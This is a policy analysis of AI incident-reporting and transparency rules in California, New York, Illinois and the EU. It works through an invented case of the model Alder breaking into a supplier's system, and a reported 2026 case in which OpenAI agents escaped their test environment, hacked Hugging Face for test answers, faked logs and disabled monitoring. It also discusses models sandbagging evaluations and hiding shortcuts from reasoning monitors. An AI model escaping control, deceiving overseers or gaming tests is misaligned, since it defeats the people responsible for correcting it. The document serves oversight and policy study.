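California already has an online portal for incident reports, run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal, which developers and members of the public can use to report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers also submit their internal-use summaries there. The office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

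Cal OES does not state there how many reports it has received or acknowledge any particular incident. The first official information should come from its yearly summary, due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports.

The summary goes to the legislature and the governor. It covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York and Illinois will also have their offices recommend changes to the law and describe relevant developments, which SB 53 does not require of Cal OES.

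Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. If the summary described a single case of a model deceiving its developer during internal use, a well-informed reader might guess which company was involved. Cal OES may therefore publish little more than the number of incidents in each category. From those counts, legislators could learn whether anyone was using the reporting system, but not what had gone wrong or how to prevent it.

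### One accident under four sets of rules

Alder's payroll break-in would be reportable everywhere if it also injured a worker. Suppose the supplier runs a warehouse in Belgium, the developer has signed the Code, and Alder is on sale in all three states. On Monday, April 19, 2027, while copying the payroll records, Alder restarts a server that also controls a conveyor belt, and the belt starts moving and breaks a worker's arm.

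The customer notices the strange login and tells the developer on Thursday, April 22. The developer cuts off Alder's access that day. Nobody connects the login with the injury until noon on Monday, April 26, when the server's logs show that the restart set the belt moving.

The table assumes that California would treat April 26 as the date of discovery.

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline | Recipient and content |
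|---|---|---|
| April 19 | The break-in and the injury | None yet, because the developer does not know |
| April 22 | The developer learns of the break-in | The EU's five-day clock starts |
| April 26, noon | The developer learns that Alder probably caused the injury | The 72-hour clocks start in New York and Illinois, and the 15-day clock starts in California |
| April 27 | The EU's initial report is due | To the AI Office and, where applicable, a Belgian authority: dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, material on its involvement, response, recommendations |
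| April 29, noon | The New York and Illinois reports are due | To New York's new office, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general: date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, and on the form whether internal use was involved |
| May 11 | The California report is due | To Cal OES: the same four items |
| May 25 | An EU update is due if the incident is unresolved and the developer filed on April 27 | To the same European authorities: any new information, including the cause if known |
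| July 19 | The EU's final report is due if the developer resolved the incident on May 20 | To the same European authorities: all nine items, including the root cause and any related pattern |

The state reports are required only if the accident counts as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. Loss of control seems to include escaping a customer's control, because the same statutes define catastrophic risk partly in terms of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This weakens an objection the developer might raise, that Alder had simply malfunctioned while working for a customer. The injury's location in Belgium does not matter, because none of the state definitions requires the harm to occur in the state.

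California's deadline is the least certain. If the developer finished its investigation on May 3 and treated that as the date of discovery, its report would be due on May 18, 29 days after the accident. The same investigation would move New York's deadline to May 6 under the more generous reading of that state's rule.

The 24-hour rule would not apply, because the developer had already cut off Alder's access when it learned of the danger. If Alder could still have restarted the server on April 26, and the developer had realised this at noon, the developer would have had until noon the next day to warn a suitable authority.

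The state reports could describe the incident in two sentences: "Alder entered a supplier's computer system without authorisation and restarted a server. This started a conveyor belt, which broke a worker's arm." The European reports would also have to explain that Alder found the password in a shared folder, why the developer's safeguards did not stop Alder from using it, and what the developer had changed.

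### Why the totals cannot be added together

Once several authorities have published yearly figures, adding them up would not give the number of serious AI incidents, because the figures would count different things. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems can differ, including their policy goals and who submits the reports. They define incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not, and developers would not have to report most of these events under any of the four sets of rules.

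Adding the totals would also count some incidents several times. The conveyor accident would probably appear in California's and New York's summaries in January 2028 and in Illinois's first summary a year later. Because the summaries are anonymous, a reader could not tell that all three included the same accident.

The number of reports may not equal the number of incidents. The Code lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. The states' yearly summaries cover incidents that officials have reviewed, so they may leave out unreviewed reports from the public. The European rules also start at a lower computing threshold and cover far more kinds of harm, so a higher European figure would not show that AI was more dangerous in Europe.

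The Code does not promise a yearly public count, but suppose the AI Office reported 12 incidents in a year and the three states reported three each. There could have been as many as 21 separate incidents if none was counted twice, or as few as 12 if the states all counted the same three and the AI Office counted them too. Readers could not tell the true number from the published figures.

A common international format would make reports easier to compare, but officials would still need a way to recognise duplicates. They could give each incident a single reference number for use in every jurisdiction, without naming the developer, but none of the four sets of rules provides for this.

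## How the reporting rules handled the 2026 OpenAI incidents

In July 2026, a little over six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Pho reported in September that California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most public information about the break-in comes from the two companies' statements, an investigation OpenAI invited, and a lawsuit the state filed in November.

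The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill, with some of their usual safeguards off. They escaped the environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Who knew what, and when

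OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' heavy activity knocked out Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the incident did not realise the agents had been using Artifactory as a message board.

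By July 8 the agents were back on the internet. Two days later they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and by July 12 they controlled servers across several of Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

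OpenAI says it discovered the activity through a security alert on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. It announced its involvement on July 21. The state's lawsuit alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The discovery date matters because SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report. If the law had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after its public announcement.

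It is less clear when OpenAI told the authorities. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16. On July 23, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had informed federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it gives no date.

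Outside investigators have confirmed only part of this timeline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their investigation covers June 26 to July 13, so it does not confirm the late-May warning or the dates on which OpenAI says it discovered and disclosed the break-in.

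### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Three of SB 53's four categories are easy to rule out. Tampering with a model's weights and loss of control both count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Neither applies, even though the agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and "loss of control" describes the event well in everyday language.

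The agents caused far less damage than the law requires for harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI says they obtained "limited private data" and credentials. Their conduct does, however, resemble one of the law's examples of such a risk, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

The deception category requires no injury and is the best basis for a contrary reading. Pho reports that the independent investigators found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deceiving the developer. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because the agents in this test were invited to attack software, not to mislead OpenAI.

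The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that capable agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". California could reply that stealing test answers is far removed from killing fifty people. That view is defensible, but it is a judgement about risk, and another official could have decided differently.

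A later OpenAI disclosure may fit the deception category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the company reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because those agents were in internal use, the exemption for tests might not apply. OpenAI's duty to report this would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much risk their behaviour revealed. If it did file a report, the public may see it only as an anonymous entry in the state's first summary.

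Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the hack. There is some support for this in the bill's text. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of a "safety incident", which included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar definition, which legislators dropped when they copied California's categories. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack increased the risk of critical harm, much as it could under SB 53's deception category.

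### Whether the European rules applied

In Europe, OpenAI probably had to report at least part of the incident. It has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on July 20, its initial report was due on July 25.

The research model did most of the damage, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI never sold this one. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exclude. OpenAI contrasted it with a "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already on the market. OpenAI also said Sol agents had repeated one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. It might argue that the copies of Sol in the test, which had reduced refusals, were also research versions.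 Under that reading, a developer would have fewer duties for a model with weakened safeguards than for the safer version it sells.

The Commission could not enforce the reporting duty until August 2, so OpenAI would have faced no immediate penalty in July for failing to report. European filings are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

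On August 21 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

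OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in easily meets that definition. The late-May warning probably does not, because the agent had only reached the internet. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems do not meet it either, unless they also exposed another company's confidential information.

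Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a suspicion that the amendments might protect OpenAI's lead, because large developers can absorb the cost of new security rules more easily than their competitors can. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even if the suspicion is right, it is a reason to look closely at the security requirements more than the reporting duty, because telling the state about a break-in costs much less than rebuilding a test environment.

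### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that it misled the public about its safeguards, knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

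Bonta sued under older laws. The cover page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. This suggests that his office did not see a failure to report as its strongest case, although the unfair competition law also lets him rely on violations of other statutes. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) explains that he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million.

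News reports of the lawsuit often repeat the claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It comes from the complaint's fifth paragraph, where Bonta says OpenAI "recently admitted" this to his office. The paragraph does not quote OpenAI's answer, define a loss of control or give the period the figure covers. The figure is therefore an allegation about what OpenAI said, and the events could range from serious break-ins to brief excursions that harmed nobody.

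Bonta also alleges that OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to, or attacked, code databases, informational websites and foreign government health databases. He accuses the company of refusing to describe "the full universe of incidents" and of answering his subpoenas mostly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

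### How much came out without a reporting duty

OpenAI published far more than SB 53's short, confidential form would have required, but it did so in stages and disclosed some of the least flattering facts late.

OpenAI (2026) named the models in its first statement, on July 21, and described its test environment as "highly isolated". Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of July Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

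The full technical report followed on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. The public learned only then that the company had missed several earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The claim about 80 losses of control became public only in November, through a lawsuit. In July, OpenAI had written about "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials elsewhere. The two statements may count different things over different periods, so they do not necessarily conflict, but a reader in July would have been unlikely to infer a number as high as 80.

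OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was also made under pressure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police, and security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for details. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no victim would have gone public. According to Constantin, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, which may mean that one company's admission makes the next one easier. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not prove they had no similar incidents.

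### Whether near misses should be reportable

The late-May internet access and the Artifactory outage were near misses that did little harm themselves but were early signs of the agents' escape. A duty to report them might have forced someone at OpenAI to connect what the internal team had seen with what the security team was repairing.

The reporting deadline would have mattered as much as the threshold. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident it opened on July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have made the report due on July 8, two days before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on July 20, after the break-in was over. Even the earlier report might have changed nothing, because SB 53 gives officials no power to halt a test and the security team might have described the event as a simple outage.

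Aviation provides the best-known case for collecting reports of near misses. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response to that crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent it more than two million reports, and it now receives roughly 100,000 a year. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. When analysts see a hazard, they alert the regulator and others who can fix it. NASA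 warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

There are too few frontier AI developers for the same arrangement to work unchanged. A report of a misread chart could be about any of thousands of pilots, whereas readers would immediately know that a report of a swarm of agents attacking a package store was about OpenAI. The main lesson of the TWA crash still applies, though. United had learned something that another airline needed to know but had no routine way to pass it on.

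American medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. The Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million device reports a year, but a large total does not rule out severe under-reporting. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the agency. The rules have become stricter since then, so the finding shows how badly a reporting system can miss problems rather than the current rate.

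To control the volume, the agency for years let some manufacturers send summaries of familiar malfunctions to a database the public could not see. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. Surgeons who had checked the public database would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. After Jewett's story, the agency ended the programme and released the old data.

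Many cybersecurity incidents also go unreported. After the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang, it found that only about 20 percent of the gang's victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement. The US cybersecurity agency has also tried to limit the number of reports. In 2024 it proposed a rule covering only substantial incidents, but still expected about 210,000 reports from some 316,000 organisations over roughly a decade.

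These numbers are the basis for the main objection to a lower threshold, which is that agencies would receive more reports than they could handle. The Californian working group that recommended incident reporting similarly warned about trivial reports. But frontier AI has very few developers. If ten companies each reported 80 events a year, using the disputed figure from the complaint, California would receive about 15 reports a week, while the Food and Drug Administration receives more than 5,000 device reports a day.

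That comparison holds only if the law defines an event sensibly. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which could require one report or hundreds. Cheating on tests is also common. In its commentary on the hack, LawAI, a legal research institute, cites METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A developer that had to report every attempt might send thousands of reports of models looking up answers, and officials could easily overlook the one about a model that had stolen an administrator's password.

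A better rule would require a developer to report whenever a model gained access, without permission, to a network or system outside its test environment, or disabled the developer's monitoring. The table applies this rule, SB 53 and OpenAI's definition of a serious incident to four events from 2026, treating OpenAI's definition as a trigger for reporting.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's definition | Unauthorised access rule |
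|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: an agent reaches the internet | No | Probably not | Yes |
| June 26: agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | No | Probably not | Yes |
| July 10–12: agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| July 19: agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | Probably not | Only if it exposed another company's secrets | Yes |

Large developers already send California summaries of internal-use risk every three months, and these could include attempts that safeguards blocked. The stapler case is a reason to publish the number of blocked attempts of each type, so that the public can see when a problem is growing.

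Developers may also hesitate to report near misses because OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring appears in the lawsuit against it. They might also investigate less or write less down. Lawmakers could reduce penalties for near misses that developers report on time, as aviation does, but they would need to keep aviation's exceptions too. Otherwise a developer could run a careless test, report the escape within 72 hours, and avoid penalties for the damage its agents did to someone else.

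## What developers must say about capabilities and limits

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, while a statement of capabilities and limits should help customers and officials prepare beforehand. People use the latter phrase for three kinds of information, which the invented model Alder can illustrate. Its *intended use*, according to its developer, is programming and office work. Its *maximum capability* is the most that testers got it to do, as shown by its 31 successes in 50 hacking exercises. A *known failure* is that it loses track of long tasks.

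None of these can replace another. Readers can't tell from a rule against hacking whether Alder is able to hack, nor can an accountant tell from a high hacking score whether it will get through a month of invoices without losing its place.

### What each law requires

All three states require every frontier developer to publish a basic list of information that includes intended use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's list also includes any "generally applicable" restrictions.

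Because of the words "generally applicable", a developer could arguably list the restrictions on ordinary customers and not mention that others have a version without them. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders without its usual guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google disclosed this arrangement, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it.

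Limited access of this kind can also trigger the duty to publish a transparency report. The California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Defenders who search hospital software for flaws are using the model, so a developer probably must publish its report when they get access, even if the public gets access later.

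The states require developers to disclose much less about maximum capability. Only large developers must report on it, and they need only summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that these summaries be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act keeps it. Software could then collect the summaries automatically, but the act, like SB 53, sets no standard fields, so two developers' files could have little in common.

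No state law requires developers to list a model's known failures. A large developer must mention a failure only if it bears on catastrophic risk, such as a tendency to evade the model's monitors.

Developers that sign Europe's Code of Practice must report to the AI Office on a model's capabilities and its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. Companies that build on the model get less information. The Code's standard documentation form has entries for intended and restricted uses but no separate entry for failures, so these companies may have to ask the developer how the model fails.

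The Code also requires a description of *intended behaviour*, which none of the states requires. A signatory must tell the AI Office what principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and what topics the model should refuse. The signatory must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. The researcher Alan Chan wrote a brief on this part of the Code in March 2026.

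Without a description of intended behaviour, it can be hard to say whether a model has failed. In the invented payroll case, Alder found a supplier's password in a shared folder and used it. The login would plainly be a failure if the developer had written that Alder should never use a password its user has not given it. But if the developer had written only that Alder should "complete tasks resourcefully", the developer could describe the same login as intended behaviour with an unfortunate result.

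| Statement | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Every frontier developer, in public | To the AI Office on request and to downstream companies |
| Intended behaviour | Not required | To the AI Office, for models with systemic risk |
| Maximum capability | Large developers, in public, as a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | To the AI Office, for models with systemic risk |
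| Known failures | Only if they bear on catastrophic risk | Tendencies that bear on systemic risk, to the AI Office; other limits to downstream companies |

### Why a limit is harder to state than an ability

A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model might succeed with better prompts, more time or another attempt.

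Even many failures leave room for doubt. Suppose Alder tries to break into one well-defended network 50 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate that fits this result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058,

or almost 6 percent. That sounds reassuring until an attacker automates the attempts. At 5.8 percent per attempt, somebody who tries 100 times has a better than 99 percent chance of getting in at least once. "Alder failed 50 times out of 50" and "Alder will get in if you let it keep trying" can both be true.

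The calculation also allows only for luck. It assumes that the attacker uses the same setup as the tester, which attackers have no reason to do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that giving a model more computing power while it works can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training computation suggests. Someone could therefore make a statement about Alder's limits false without changing Alder, by writing better software around it or paying for longer runs.

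A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. If it can recognise a test, it might give wrong answers that it would not give a customer, and the developer would then report a limit that does not exist. Google gave "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" its own heading among Argon's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, so results distorted in this way would mostly understate what the model can do.

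Some limits are judgements that no single test could settle. Google found that with Argon "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and also that some components of the work are being automated while humans remain involved. Whether an acceleration is significant depends on the threshold Google chooses, and the answer could change as its researchers learn to hand over more of their work.

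### What a usable statement includes

"Alder cannot break into a well-defended network" is nearly useless to a regulator, who can't tell how the developer knows or how long it will stay true. A better version might read:

> In February 2027, Alder failed all 50 attempts to enter a test network that had current security updates. Its refusals were turned off, and it had ordinary security tools and four hours per attempt. The result is consistent with a success rate of up to 6 percent under these conditions. Better tools may raise that rate, so this finding expires on August 31, 2027. We will retest sooner if we give Alder new tools or a larger computing budget, or if anyone shows that it can enter a comparable network.

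This gives the conditions of the test, a margin for error, the events that would trigger an update and an expiry date after which readers should stop relying on the claim. The conditions summarize what a full evaluation report should contain. The 6 percent covers only chance, so the developer should also leave a gap between the measured result and the level it would consider dangerous, in case its testers missed a better method.

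The EU Code requires much of this. Signatories must build in safety margins that allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. They must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. If those reasons no longer hold, they must update the report. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its uses have not changed in any relevant way.

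SB 53 is much weaker here. The developer has to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, and a large developer defines "substantially" in its own safety framework. If an outside company sold a toolkit that let Alder enter well-defended networks, the developer would not have to publish a new report, because it had not modified the model. The old statement would not have been illegal either, because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law does not expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was true when published, though repeating it after learning about the toolkit could count as misleading.

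In practice, updates have been up to the developer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says Google may update its model cards "from time-to-time", so readers have no date after which they should distrust a card.

Putting an expiry date on every sentence in an eighty-page report would waste time, and retesting old models costs money. Lawmakers could require expiry dates only for the claims that a developer relies on when it decides a model is safe to release. If Alder's developer justified weaker safeguards by saying that Alder cannot enter defended networks, that claim should expire, but a statement that Alder's Latin is mediocre would not need to.

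### Three names for cyber risk

Comparing developers would be most useful in cybersecurity, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking. But SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds, and developers' risk levels differ in name and meaning.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines two levels of model capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model could remove bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

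OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Later that year, a LessWrong post, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open...*, described OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model as having "critical cybersecurity capabilities", apparently a reference to the level above High.

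Google uses "critical" differently from OpenAI. In its report to the OECD, Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", so even the lowest is "critical". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. That is probably closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one. A reader who saw that one company's model had reached a "critical" cyber level and another's only "High" could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

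Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3, are different again because they describe the protections applied to a model, much as biosafety levels describe the protections in a laboratory. The company's May 2025 policy set capability thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but promised only further study of cyber operations. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without changing its ASL. Anthropic has reported such changes in other ways. Charnock and colleagues say that before it released its Mythos model, it disclosed detailed benchmark results and a significant leap in cyber capabilities. Reporting a leap shows readers how much a model has improved on the previous one, but not its absolute level of capability.

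| Developer | Name of the level | What the level describes | Cyber threshold in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | The model's capability | Two, from automating attacks to breaking into hardened systems unaided |
| Google | Critical Capability Level | The capability at which severe harm becomes more likely without safeguards | One, based on how much the model helps attackers |
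| Anthropic | AI Safety Level | The protections around the model | No formal threshold |

The companies also mean different things by serious harm. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could truthfully report that a model falls below the developer's own threshold even though the model poses a risk California considers catastrophic.

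Comparing a single company's reports over time is no easier. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed four areas of risk and described the company's work on misalignment as exploratory. Eleven months later, Google's report on Argon had a full chapter on loss of control. In that report, Google also measured some risks, though apparently not cyber, against an additional set of thresholds called TCLs. These changes are probably improvements, but they prevent readers from comparing the two reports heading by heading.

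If every developer had to use the same levels, a bad scale would affect all of them, and they would have less room to improve on it. A smaller step would be to have each developer answer one common question in addition to giving its own label. A suitable question, already in the state laws, is whether the model could, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would give its answer, how confident it is and what evidence would change its mind. Officials could compare those answers without having to learn labels such as ASL.

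### A weakness that Google disclosed

Google's account of a training error is an example of a useful statement about a failure. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of another model, to catch bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

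The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The training had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. Someone monitoring only its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Dragan and Popa gave this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

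They also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Reporting the attempts to game grading makes the sabotage result easier to believe, though a number would be more useful than "rare".

Google's account of the training error is more useful to outsiders than a general warning that "monitoring may be imperfect". Google gave the cause, the size of the effect and the practical lesson that a model that mentions cheating less in its reasoning may still cheat as much. Other developers can check their own training for the same mistake. SB 53 probably did not require Google to publish any of this. The law covers summaries of risk assessments for deployed models, and a company could summarise the final model's results without explaining what went wrong in a training run.

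Similar mistakes have happened elsewhere. *A review of investigating the consequences of accidentally...*, a Redwood Research commentary on an OpenAI blog post, reports that in some of OpenAI's training runs, the grading models could see the reasoning of the models they graded. Anthropic had made the same kind of error in 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

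These disclosures can't be ranked against one another because Anthropic's 8 percent measures how often graders saw the reasoning, while Google's figures measure how a model's behaviour changed. The damage from exposure depends on whether the graders punished or ignored what they saw, so a small exposure could do more damage than a large one. To compare the companies, a reader needs both measures from each.

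Developers also disclose weaknesses that come from a model's abilities rather than from a mistake. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's system card confirms that reading Astra's reasoning catches much less than reading the earlier Sol model's reasoning did, partly because Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before the public knows it exists. During that time the model may write the developer's code, produce training data and test other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, leave exploitable flaws in code or poison its successors' training data.

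Their proposal covers any model that does such privileged work, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers have defined internal deployment as use by the developer alone, but under that definition the reports would stop covering a model once it went on sale, even if it still ran half the company's experiments. The table lists some of the questions the proposal would have developers answer, alongside information that companies have already published voluntarily.

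| Category | Questions for the developer | Already published |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models relate to public ones, and where are they more capable? How much of the computing power for running models inside the company do they use? | Anthropic's benchmark results for Mythos before its release |
| Usage | What work do they do, and how long do they run without human direction? | OpenAI's statement that researchers used Codex to monitor and debug a training run |
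| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor them, and has it tried to fool the monitors? | OpenAI's description of how it monitors internal coding agents |
| Governance | Who has access, what uses does the company forbid, and how does it respond to bad behaviour? | Anthropic's 24-hour period of alignment testing before wide internal use of Mythos Preview |

If developers find the whole list too much, Charnock and colleagues would start by asking which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how the capabilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

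The last of these is the most promising for comparisons because the answer is a number, but what counts toward that number would need a definition. A company could have people review 95 percent of the changes and leave an AI agent to approve the 5 percent that matter most. It might be better to ask what proportion of the changes above some level of importance are reviewed by people.

They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. A report for a quarter in which little changed might need only a page. They prefer a regular stand-alone report to a section in each model's system card, because some internal uses are unrelated to any particular release. They also cite a proposal by other researchers to require a new report if something invalidates the developer's *safety case*, its argument for why a use is safe.

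California's quarterly summaries fit this timetable but cover much less. SB 53 doesn't specify what an assessment of internal use should cover or how long the summary should be, and Charnock and colleagues find the same lack of detail in the European rules. A developer could describe its conclusions in a paragraph and leave out who uses the model, how long it runs unsupervised and whether it has ever disabled a monitor. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, so outside researchers cannot point out what is missing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a redacted version, which would take little extra work once they had written the confidential one.

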